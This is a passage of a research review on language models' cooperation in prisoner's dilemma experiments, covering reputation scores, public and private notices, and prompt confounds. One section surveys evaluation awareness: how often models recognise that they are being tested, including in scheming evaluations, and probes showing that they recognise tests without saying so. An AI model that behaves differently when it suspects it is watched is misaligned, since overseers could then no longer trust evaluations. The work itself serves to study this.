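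They also checked whether each set of choices and estimates fitted the Charness and Rabin formula. It fitted 97% of GPT-4's answers, 84.5% of GPT-3.5's and 79% of people's. They conclude that GPT-4 pursues its apparent goals at least as consistently as people do. But the formula also fitted 72.5% of randomly generated answers, so a good fit is much weaker evidence of consistency than it seems.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives further evidence that predictions and choices go together. It examines what a model's reasoning implies about its opponent in repeated games. Against an opponent who copied its previous move, the model misidentified the strategy in almost half of the rounds, but when it identified the strategy correctly, it learned to cooperate in return. Against an opponent who moved at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of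 the time but made the best choice 87% of the time, because it tended to defect when unsure. So a model can choose well even when it predicts poorly, and a correlation between predictions and choices doesn't show which caused the other.

Researchers could also score whether a choice is the best reply to the model's stated prediction of its opponent's move, as *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does. If the prediction includes several possible moves, this method weights each by the words the model uses to describe its likelihood. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, however, defection is the best reply to every prediction, so the score would only show how often the model defected. The score works in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply only if the opponent is likely enough to cooperate.

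Asking players to predict what a stranger will do may change the choice they make next. This is hard to avoid with people, but researchers can ask a model for its prediction in a separate run where it makes no choice. They can also put a prediction in the prompt, for example by saying that the stranger has a score of −4 but that 90% of players in this position cooperate. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) does something similar in a trust game, giving models either their own earlier beliefs or deliberately altered ones and checking whether their behaviour matches.

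### Rewarding kindness or following a rule

If the opponent has no move to make, or the model already knows the opponent's move, the model has no need to predict what the opponent will do. But neither design distinguishes a model that rewards kindness from one that follows a rule that good people deserve help. These two motives often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when a stranger counts as "good" without having helped anyone.

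In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, the partners' reputations came from a questionnaire, so there was no past kindness to reward. The three newer models still cooperated about 20 percentage points more with the well-regarded partners, which is consistent with either prediction or a learned rule. But the same models always cooperated in the harmony game, which counts against the simplest version of the rule, that bad people deserve no help. If the models had learned such a rule, it wasn't strong enough to make them give up even a few points in the game.

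A helping game could test this by varying how many points recipients had given up to help others in the past. Two recipients might both have helped five times out of five, but one gave up 5 points each time and the other gave up nothing. A model that rewards kindness should favor the one who gave up points, while a model that responds only to whether someone counts as good should favor neither.

### Justified defection

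A rule about good people also needs a way to decide who is good, and a score can mislead. Two strangers, Ana and Ben, might each have the history C C C C D and a score of +3. Ana's last partner had defected five times in a row, while Ben's had cooperated five times in a row. Under image scoring, both lose a point for defecting. Under the standing rule, only Ben loses his good standing, because Ana's refusal to cooperate with a defector is justified.

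Zhu and colleagues call a rule first-order if it uses only a player's own actions, and second-order if it also uses the partner's reputation. The table compares image scoring, which is first-order, with three second-order rules, including simple standing, the one just described.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
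| Refused a good recipient (Ben) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient (Ana) | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

A model can't tell Ana from Ben in SODE's prompts. If the prompts described their earlier partners in a prisoner's dilemma, a model might cooperate more with Ana simply because she seems more likely than Ben to cooperate with a decent stranger. In a helping game, a model that helps Ana more often must be taking the reason for her refusal into account. A model that helps them equally may still be responding as people do, since people made little allowance for justified refusals in Milinski and colleagues' 2001 experiment.

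### How language models judge these cases

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to act as observers of such cases. Each prompt tells the model that it previously thought the recipient was good or bad, and that the donor has now helped the recipient or refused to. The model must then call the donor "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five wordings, 16 names and several kinds of request to produce 43,200 prompts, 10,800 for each row of the table above.

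The next table shows how often seven of the models called the donor good.

| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 15% | 100% | 62% | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
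| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 0% | 61% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |

The models largely agreed about donors who faced a good recipient. The main exception was Llama 2 7B, which called nearly everyone good. The models disagreed about Ana's case, in which the donor refused a bad recipient. Ten of the 21 called such a donor good more than half the time. But all except Llama 2 7B judged refusing a bad recipient at least slightly more leniently than refusing a good one.

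Llama 3.1 8B is also one of SODE's two instruction-tuned models. It judged nearly every refusal to be bad, so it would hardly distinguish Ana from Ben. Larger and newer versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing in most model families, but not in the Llama and Gemma families.

The judgements depended on the details of the story. When the prompt named a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit of helping, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a recipient with a bad reputation than when it left these details vague. Changing the names shifted the averages by up to nearly 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help, so their percentages cover only the prompts they answered.

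Extra instructions could change the rule a model followed. When Pires and colleagues asked four of the models to help maximize cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, its approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 2%.

### What the judgements would do to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who adopt a language model's judgements. Each player always helps, never helps or helps only those with a good reputation, and players tend to copy strategies that earn more. When recipients gain five times what donors give up, and everyone shares the same opinion of each player, the rate of helping is about 96% under the stern judging rule, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced a rate close to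 the maximum. GPT-4o's judgements were close to simple standing but led to little cooperation, because the model sometimes excused donors who had refused to help recipients with a good reputation.

The order changes when players form their own opinions and don't share them. Cooperation falls almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's judgements, but there is still a moderate amount under Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Suppose two observers disagree about whether Ana's last partner was bad. Under stern judging, they will also disagree about Ana, and then about anyone who refuses her, so one error spreads. Image scoring ignores the partner's reputation, so the disagreement doesn't affect how they judge Ana. A model that ignores the reasons for a defection may therefore be following the more robust rule when information is poor.

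In these simulations the language models only judge, and the simulated players do the helping. A model that approves of Ana might still keep its point rather than help her. To test whether a model's judgments match its choices, researchers could have the same model judge Ana and Ben in one run and decide privately in another whether to help each of them. If it helps the one it calls good, even though their scores are equal, its own view of who deserves help predicts its choices better than the score does.

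## Why a model might cooperate more when its choice is public

The prompt for a public trial in SODE describes "a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma" and then says that future opponents will see the model's choice. These statements conflict, because having future opponents means the model has more rounds to play. The prompt doesn't explain how to reconcile them, so a model's choice may depend on which statement influences it more.

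The public notice adds both an audience and the prospect of future interactions, while the private notice removes both. Jung and colleagues measure the two together as "image concern."

At least four explanations could account for a positive observability effect:

- The model gives weight to how it appears to others, even if they can never reward or punish it. This is image concern.
- The model expects later opponents to treat it better if it has a good record. This is strategic reputation building.
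- The model adds the reputation points to its game points, as if they were worth the same.
- The model takes the notice as a hint about which answer the researcher wants, and gives that answer.

Jung and colleagues published reasoning passages only from the repeated games, so readers can't check whether the models mentioned future opponents in the public trials.

### What a better reputation is worth

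Whether an agent gains from building a reputation strategically depends on how many future opponents it will face and how they respond to its score. The calculations here are arithmetic based on SODE's published figures and do not appear in the paper.

A model that cooperates earns 1 + p fewer points in the current round than if it defects, where p is the probability that the stranger cooperates. If p is one half, the difference is 1.5 points. In return, the model's reputation rises by one point instead of falling by one, which leaves it two points higher than if the model had defected.

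Suppose that future opponents respond to the model's score as SODE's reasoning models responded to strangers' scores. Those models cooperated 53.2 percentage points more with high scorers than with low scorers, whose average scores were eight points apart. If the response is even across the scale, two score points raise the chance of cooperation by 0.532 × 2/8 = 0.133. An opponent who cooperates instead of defecting gives the model 4 extra points if the model defects in that round, and 3 if it cooperates. The better score is therefore worth

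0.133 × 4 = 0.53 points, or 0.133 × 3 = 0.40 points,

with each future opponent. A model that plans to defect later recovers its 1.5 points after about three opponents, and one that plans to cooperate later needs about four. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Chance that the current stranger cooperates | Cost of cooperating | Opponents needed if they respond like the reasoning models | Opponents needed if they respond like the instruction-tuned models |
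|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 2.1 to 2.8 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.5 points | 2.8 to 3.8 | 4.0 to 5.4 |
| 90% | 1.9 points | 3.6 to 4.8 | 5.1 to 6.8 |

This assumes the effect on the score lasts. The strangers' scores add up only their recent choices. If the model's own score covered its last five choices, five later opponents would see a score that includes the current choice, which is enough in most of these cases.

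The prompt doesn't specify the number of future opponents. A purely strategic model should cooperate in every public trial if it assumes there will be ten, and never cooperate if it assumes there will be only one. Since that assumption could vary between runs, a modest observability effect like the reasoning models' 0.116 doesn't rule out purely strategic behavior.

If a model cooperates strategically to build its reputation, its observability effect should be larger with low scorers than with high scorers. The benefit to its reputation is the same whoever the current stranger is, but the model gives up fewer points by cooperating with a stranger who is likely to defect. If a better reputation is worth 1.5 points in total, a strategic model should cooperate with strangers who have less than an even chance of cooperating, and defect against the rest.

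Jung and colleagues could check this with the data they already have, although their paper shows the difference at each score only in a chart. But a larger effect with low scorers wouldn't prove the models were being strategic, because a model that already cooperates with most high scorers in private has little room to cooperate with more of them in public.

Another clue comes from SODE's repeated games, where Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. With the reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 0.53 to 0.80. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hardly changed. So a sentence about the future can strongly affect at least one of the reasoning models.

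The researchers did not try this reminder in the reputation trials. If Qwen cooperates in public for strategic reasons, a reminder about later rounds should make it cooperate more there and make little difference in private, where its choice can't affect its reputation.

### Counting reputation as points

A model could also cooperate in public without considering future opponents, because it counts reputation points as part of its own score. SODE's template shows the payoffs, the stranger's public score and the changes in reputation as signed numbers. Mutual cooperation earns "+3", the stranger in the published example has a score of "+3", and cooperating changes the model's reputation by "+1". In the repeated games, the prompt also tells the model to maximize its "total score". The simplified template for the reputation trials doesn't show a goal, but if those trials used the same one, a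 model might well include its public score in the total.

The table shows what happens to the model's payoffs if it adds 1 point for cooperating and subtracts 1 for defecting.

| | Stranger plays C | Stranger plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Model plays C** | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Model plays D** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Cooperating now earns 3p + 1 points on average and defecting earns 4p. Cooperating therefore earns 1 − p more points, unless the stranger is certain to cooperate (p = 1), when the two earn the same. By this arithmetic, the public notice turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which a selfish player has no reason to defect.

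An agent that always did this, and cooperated when the totals were equal, would cooperate in every public trial. The three reasoning models can't all have done so, because they cooperated with at most 47% of low scorers. Half of those trials were public, so always cooperating in public would have made that rate at least 50%.

One of the three models could still have counted reputation as points every time. If it did, and the other two ignored the notice, then given the class average of 0.116, this model would have cooperated in about 65% of its private trials (1 − 3 × 0.116 = 0.652). This is quite possible, and separate results for each model would show whether it happened.

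### Doing what the notice seems to ask for

Instruction-tuned models learn to follow requests, and reasoning models usually do too, so a notice that awards "+1 for C" could work as a request to cooperate. The private notice could discourage cooperation, because a promise of anonymity may suggest that the researcher expects behavior worth hiding.

SODE can't show whether the public notice raised cooperation or the private notice lowered it, because every trial had one or the other. Even the ten control trials used the private notice. Trials with no notice would help distinguish these explanations.

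*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) shows that a single sentence in the prompt can have a large effect on this kind of choice. Chen put model agents into groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and asked each agent to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. The prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. Before the agents had any shared history, they made all-or-nothing splits in 54% to 58% of cases. That rate fell to 25% when Chen deleted only the sentence about receiving nothing, and to zero when agents could keep points for themselves.

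Chen then tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models on two versions of the task, one where giving was free and one where the model lost something by giving. When giving was free, twelve of the OpenAI models strongly favored their own group, by more than 3 points out of 10. In all twelve, that preference shrank by about 2 to 7 points when giving meant a loss. Chen concludes that models tend to act out their group membership when giving is free, and mostly stop when they lose something by it.

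Models already give up 1 or 2 points when they cooperate in SODE, so they sacrificed points by cooperating more when observed. But this doesn't rule out that they were following a hint, because Chen's agents still favoured their own group by about 2 points after giving reduced their own payoff.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested model agents for classic findings from psychology, and some of the effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A model may therefore show a familiar human pattern because the prompt makes clear which pattern to show.

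### Separating an audience from a future

The cooperation studies of language models don't test the effect of having an audience separately from the effect of expecting future interactions, but Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did so for conformity in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. Their models took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The researchers gave the model a private preference for one fruit, told it that several other people preferred the other, and measured how often it voted with them.

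In one version the ballot was anonymous, and in another everyone could see who had voted for what. Votes were also public in two further versions, but the model was told in one that its vote would affect a later evaluation of its performance, and in the other that it would continue to work with the same group. The researchers collected 120 votes for each version.

| Change to the prompt | Models that conformed more |
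|---|---|
| Named ballot instead of anonymous | 4 of 6 |
| Named ballot that affects a later evaluation | 5 of 6 |
| Named ballot and continued work with the group | 4 of 6 |

An audience alone changed how four of the models voted. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when its vote would affect a later evaluation, and more when it would keep working with the group. Llama-3.1-70B conformed every time with a named ballot, so adding future consequences couldn't raise its rate further.

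These results suggest that the observability effect may have different causes in different models. A model like GPT-5.1 might ignore an audience that has no power over it, while other models might respond to any audience. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the two instruction-tuned models in SODE, didn't react to any of the changes, which fits the small observability effect of 0.039 for instruction-tuned models.

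Voting for a fruit is still very different from cooperating, because the models gave up no points to agree with the group and their interests didn't conflict with anyone else's. The evaluation notice may also have suggested that agreeing was the right answer, so we can't tell whether the models were concerned about consequences or following a hint.

### Notices that would tell the explanations apart

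Researchers could use the same method in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by replacing SODE's public notice with several narrower ones. For each notice, the table shows whether each explanation predicts more cooperation than under an ordinary private notice.

| What the model reads | Image concern | Strategic reputation building | Counting reputation as points | Following a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
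| An observer will read the choice but can never affect the model, and there is no score | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| A program will use the choice to decide how later partners treat the model, and no person will see it | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Later opponents will see a description of the choice in words, with no reputation points | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The choice is public, and the model will meet a stated number of later opponents | Yes, whatever the number | Yes, if the number is large enough | Yes, if the notice awards points | Yes, whatever the number |
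| The choice is private, but the researchers consider C the better answer | No | No | No | Yes |

In the top row, a person observes the model's choice but cannot affect how the model fares later. The prompt should say that this person will never play, will not advise anyone who does, and has no influence over the model's points. In the next row, the choice can affect how a program treats the model later, but no person sees it. Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment separated people's incentives to build a reputation from their responses to others' records, but people with public scores still knew both that others could see their choices and that those choices could affect how they were treated later.

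Researchers could test the counting explanation by removing the reputation numbers from the prompt and saying instead that later opponents will know whether the model cooperated or defected. They could also keep the numbers but divide every reputation score and every change in reputation by ten. A strategic player should behave as before, because later opponents would respond in the same way. A model that adds the numbers together would gain only 0.2 points of reputation by cooperating instead of defecting, which is less than the 1 to 2 points it gives up.

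Stating the number of later opponents works best if the prompt also says how they respond to the model's choice. It could say, for example, that the current opponent has a 50% chance of cooperating, and that later opponents cooperate with 60% of players who cooperated in this round and 40% of those who defected. Cooperating now then gains the model 0.6 points per later opponent if it plans to cooperate with them, or 0.8 if it plans to defect. A model that only maximizes points should therefore defect if it will meet one later opponent, but cooperate if it will meet three.

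Researchers should vary the number within a one-shot trial instead of adding rounds. Tewolde and colleagues expected less cooperation when further rounds were less likely, but their results for repeated play may partly reflect how they averaged the rounds.

Image concern and following a hint are the hardest explanations to separate, because an agent that wants to look good must also work out what its audience approves of. The private hint in the last row partly separates them. If it raises cooperation as much as an observer does, the hint alone may explain the observer's effect, but this is unlikely if the observer raises cooperation much more.

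### Observed and unobserved debates

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* compares several kinds of observer, but it measured language, not cooperation. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 ten-round debates, each between four copies of GPT-5.2, on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. The five versions of the instructions, each used in 20 debates, differed only in what the agents were told about being observed.

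The main measure was the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo calculated how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds, and also measured average message length.

| What the agents were told | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating them | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
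| They are under observation, with no university named | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
| Fifth condition, described inconsistently | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody is observing them | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

The differences in word variety are weak evidence that observation matters. The overall test was significant (p = 0.031), but after correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was between observation by university researchers and an audience without monitoring. The observed and unobserved debates, the comparison closest to SODE's, did not differ significantly.

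Message length gave a clearer result. Agents with an audience that wasn't monitoring them wrote longer messages than agents in any other condition, but only by about 3%. This shows that GPT-5.2 can respond to the description of an audience, but not that it would give up points to impress one.

The fifth condition could have been the most useful, but the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. According to the methods section, an automated AI auditor was observing the agents and no humans were, but according to the theory section, the condition described an unobserved setting in different words. The condition's label and the limitations discussion both call it a paraphrase, which fits the theory section better.

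The meaning of the intermediate result depends on which description is right. If an AI auditor was watching, it might mean that GPT-5.2 responds less to an AI observer than to a human one. If nobody was watching, it shows only how a different wording affects the unobserved condition. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that human observers have a stronger effect than AI observers, but the data don't establish this even if the methods section is right, because the fifth condition didn't differ significantly from any other.

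The paper reports a replication of the other four conditions, but not of the fifth. In three of those four, the averages from the two runs match to a tenth of a percentage point, although independent runs of this size would typically differ by one or two points. This makes it doubtful that the runs were independent.

### How often models recognize an evaluation

All of these notices depend on the model believing what it reads. A model that recognizes an experiment may not believe them, and several research groups have measured how often models recognize experiments.

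*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, examines 576 studies that used language models to simulate social behaviour. Six recent models were given the instructions from these studies and asked to infer what each study was about. They were right in 65.2% of cases overall and in 77.1% of cases for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust. In a smaller pilot review, older models had recognized the purpose of 50.8% of the studies, but that review covered a different set of studies.

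Models can behave differently when they recognise the theory being tested. The researchers repeated an experiment on social balance, the idea that friendships and rivalries tend towards certain patterns, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt spelled out all the relationships, 60.7% of groups ended up balanced, and the models mentioned the theory in their reasoning. The share fell to 34.4% when the agents had varied backgrounds and had to infer the relationships from conversation. The two setups differed in several ways, so recognition may not account for the whole difference.

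In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied whether models recognize that they are being tested, which is different from recognizing what an experiment is about. They collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of ordinary use, then asked 12 models questions about where each transcript came from. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random example of ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

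The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. Among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Li and colleagues also summarize an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), in which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acted as an agent.

These scores probably overstate how often models recognize a test on their own. The researchers asked the models directly, and a question that mentions evaluation may prompt a suspicion the model wouldn't otherwise have had. They treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided the models answer honestly. The transcripts also came largely from short questions, chats and coding sessions, so the scores don't apply directly to a prisoner's dilemma.

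Researchers can count how often models mention a test unprompted instead of asking them whether they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models without extended reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but they may still have recognized the tests.

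Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied linear probes to six open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, which SODE also tested. Linear probes are simple formulas for detecting a particular distinction in a model's internal activity. They built each probe by comparing prompts that mentioned a real user with otherwise similar prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, then tested whether the probe could separate real conversations from benchmark questions.

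At the best layer, the probes had an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. However, 94.6% of Qwen3-8B's written answers and 96.8% of Olmo3-7B's contained no sign that the model recognized a test. Across prompts, the internal signal correlated only weakly with the written remarks, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model.

The probes may partly detect differences in style, since real conversations don't read like benchmark questions. Even so, a model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it treats the situation as real. In SODE, for example, a reasoning model could repeat the private notice in its thinking without mentioning any doubts about it.

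### Doubts about a private notice

SODE's private notice also gives a model a specific reason to doubt it. The notice says that the action "will not be recorded", but the same prompt asks for a written justification and a choice in a machine-readable format, so somebody evidently wants to collect the answer. Jung and colleagues did record every private choice, because they needed the choices to calculate a cooperation rate.

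If a model treats private choices as observed, its measured observability effect will understate its response to observation. Suppose a model would respond to observation as strongly as Engelmann and Fischbacher's students, by 37 percentage points, but treats the private notice as true in only 31% of private trials and behaves in the rest as it would in public. Its measured effect would be 0.31 × 37, or about 11.5 points, close to the reasoning models' 11.6 points in SODE. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often these models treat the notice as true.

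A model may also doubt the public notice and suspect that there are no future opponents, which is true in SODE. If it cares only about points, it should then defect in public as well as in private. If it cares about its image and assumes that the researchers can see everything, it should behave equally well in both. Making the choice public would therefore have no effect on either model, despite their different motives.

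A model that recognizes the experiment as a test of reputation may also make the measured effect too large, by cooperating in public and defecting in private because that is the expected result. Since recognition can make the effect look either too large or too small, researchers can't correct for it just by raising or lowering their estimate.

A private notice would be more believable if it said that the researchers will record the choice but no other player will learn about it. The public notice could also disclose the recording, then say that later players will see the choice. Since the researchers would see the choice in both conditions, the comparison would measure only the effect of the later players.

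The researchers could also make the public notice true by running further rounds with opponents who see the model's earlier choice. This would take little extra work, because the opponents could be other models. In separate runs, they could ask the model who will see its choice and how many later opponents it expects, without asking it to play. The model might not answer honestly, and the questions might raise new suspicions. But if it gave the same answers after both notices, finding that it cooperated equally under both would not be evidence that it doesn't care about its reputation.

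## How wording, labels and familiar games can imitate a response to reputation

A model's choices may also depend on the text of a trial rather than on anyone's reputation. It might repeat a letter that keeps appearing, or play a familiar game the way it learned to in training. Some features of the text change with the stranger's record, so they can create a reputation gradient by themselves. Features that are the same in every trial, such as the name of the game, can't create a difference between high and low scorers on their own, but they can make an existing one much larger or smaller.

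### Copying letters from the history

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next piece of text is, given all the text so far. Its training text is full of lists and repeated phrases, so it tends to continue patterns in its input. In SODE, the history C C C D C uses the same two letters the model must choose between, and four of the five are C. A model might answer C simply because C is common in the history.

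Suppose a model repeats a letter picked at random from the history. If +3 histories have five moves, as in the published example, and +4 and +5 histories contain only Cs, the model cooperates with 93% of high scorers and, by the same logic, 7% of low scorers, a gradient of 87 percentage points. To produce SODE's gradients, the reasoning models would need to copy this way in 61% of trials and the instruction-tuned models in 43%, with both ignoring the record in their remaining trials.

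There is some evidence that models copy earlier choices in games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* examines Llama-3-8B's next-word probabilities after histories in which both players had made the same choice 5 to 24 times. When the actions had neutral names, Circle and Square, the model gave the repeated action a probability of 85% to 93%. When they were called Cooperate and Defect, it gave Defect only about 63% after repeated defection, so the familiar words partly counteracted the tendency to copy.

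The repeated action was also a sensible choice in these games, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the same model played close to sensibly in only 8% of 48 randomly generated games. SODE's models write a justification before they answer, which may reduce direct copying.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, a model's next choice generally depended more on its own previous choice than on its partner's. The model could be copying here too, by repeating its previous choice, or it could just be following a steady strategy.

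Researchers can detect copying by changing how the history relates to the answer. The table shows the gradient that each explanation predicts.

| What the model reads | Copying letters | Using the opponent's record |
|---|---|---|
| History and answer both use C and D, as in SODE | Positive | Positive |
| History says "helped" or "refused", answer is J or F | Zero | Positive |
| X means cooperate in the history but defect in the answer, and Y the reverse | Negative | Positive |
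| C and D history of a player from another experiment, whom the model will never meet | Positive | Zero |

The version with X and Y separates the explanations most clearly, but it may confuse a small model. A model might also treat the unrelated player's history as evidence of how people generally play. To avoid this, researchers could show both histories in every trial and vary them independently.

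*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses a similar control. Each trial draws one of six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and the letter that means "cooperate" can change between rounds, so repeating an old letter doesn't consistently lead to cooperation. Neutral names alone aren't enough. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions blue and yellow and never names the game in the prompt, but when partners stay the same, the prompt still lists both players' earlier choices.

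Copying the history can't explain SODE's observability effect, because public and private trials have the same kinds of history. But the public notice mentions C and then D when it explains the reputation points, while the private notice mentions neither. A private notice that began "Your choice of C or D is anonymous" would remove most of this difference.

### Histories of different lengths

Each C in a SODE history adds a point to the score and each D subtracts one, so a history of K choices with d defections has a score of

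(K − d) − d = K − 2d.

Since 2d is always even, the score is odd when K is odd and even when K is even. Five choices can give −5, −3, −1, +1, +3 or +5, and four can give −4, −2, 0, +2 or +4. No single value of K can give all 11 scores from −5 to +5, so K must vary with the score. Jung and colleagues don't give a value for K, and their only example has five choices.

This weakens their interpretation that the reasoning models cooperate less at +5 than at +4 because they are exploiting trustworthy strangers. If histories have at most five choices, +4 can only be C C C C and +5 can only be C C C C C. Neither stranger has defected, and the only difference is that the model has seen one more choice by the stranger with +5.

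A simple estimate of the chance that a stranger will cooperate again is (number of Cs + 1)/(K + 2). This gives 83% for the stranger with +4 and 86% for the one with +5. With SODE's payoffs, the gain from defecting rises only from 1.83 to 1.86 points, which gives an agent little reason to start exploiting someone.

If even scores come from six choices, a stranger with +4 has defected once, and the estimate is 75%. Exploitation would then be a more plausible explanation, but the histories would still differ in length, which can matter on its own. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that the number of past rounds in the prompt affected how often Llama 2 cooperated with an opponent who always defected.

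The dip could also arise because the stranger's score of "+5" matches the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, while "+4" matches no payoff. A model that links the score to the payoff would be more likely to defect at +5. The same effect should appear in public trials, but Jung and colleagues mention the dip only in private ones.

The reputation gradient is less vulnerable to differences in history length. High and low scorers have equally long histories on average if positive and negative scores of the same size have histories of the same length. Researchers could avoid the problem entirely by always showing five choices and using only the six odd scores.

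### The score or the history

SODE always shows the score and the history together, and the score follows from the history. A model could count the letters and ignore the score, or check whether the score has a plus or minus sign and ignore the letters. Either method would produce the same gradient, so the gradient can't show which one the model used. The difference matters because a model that uses only the score can't be copying letters.

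The score may be easier for some models to use than the history. When Fontana and colleagues left running totals out of an early version of their prompt, Llama 2 had to work them out from the history, and it became much worse at answering questions about them. The format of the history can also affect choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that cooperation differed significantly between prompts that presented past rounds in different ways.

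The simplest control is to show some models only the score and others only the history. Researchers could also have the score cover the last 20 choices and the history only the last five, so that one could be good and the other bad without contradiction.

| | Score over 20 choices | Last five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger 1 | +10 (15 C, 5 D) | D D C D D |
| Stranger 2 | −10 (5 C, 15 D) | C C D C C |

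A model that relies on the score should cooperate more with the first stranger, and one that relies on the letters should cooperate more with the second. Recent behaviour may be a better guide to what someone will do next, so favouring the second stranger wouldn't prove copying. To check whether a plus or minus sign alone affects cooperation, researchers could replace the score with a meaningless number, such as a random player code of +3 or −3.

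### A familiar game

SODE's prompt names the prisoner's dilemma, one of the most widely discussed games in the social sciences. A model may therefore rely on what it has learned about the game instead of the payoffs it is given.

Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow the payoffs by reversing them. In the standard version, two prisoners each serve 1 year if both cooperate and 3 years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves 5 years. The reversed version swaps "cooperate" and "defect" throughout, so a model that follows the payoffs should swap its answers too.

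Ong ran GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 20 times in each condition, with and without an instruction to reason first. One wording named the iterated (repeated) prisoner's dilemma. A second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". A third, neutral wording described a competition in which players lose dollars and choose X or Y, where Y replaced "defect". The table shows how often each model defected in the first round, with the standard payoffs and then the reversed ones.

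| Model | Game named | Name left out | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 0% → 35% | 5% → 100% |
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 70% | 25% → 70% |
| Mistral-Nemo, reasoning first | 0% → 0% | 10% → 15% | 11% → 75% |
| Mistral-Nemo, no reasoning | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models always chose "cooperate", even when the consequences of that choice were reversed. With neutral wording, they mostly chose according to the payoffs.

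Ong suggests that reasoning may make models rely more on what they presume, because when the name was missing, GPT-4o adapted less often if it reasoned first. The difference was 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 58 points based on 20 runs per condition. But under the neutral wording, GPT-4o adapted more often when it reasoned. The 11% in the table is impossible with exactly 20 runs, so a few answers must be missing.

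Both models date from 2024, and Ong didn't test any models trained for extended reasoning. The newer models in de Melo and colleagues' harmony game did respond to a change in payoffs, so current models may rely less on familiar words.

In Ong's experiment, both models justified cooperating by citing tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In SODE, a model could misapply this rule by copying what the stranger last did to someone else, which would produce a large reputation gradient. Jung and colleagues could check for this mistake in their existing data by comparing strangers with the same score, such as C C C D C and C C C C D. A model that misapplies tit-for-tat should cooperate with the first and defect against the second.

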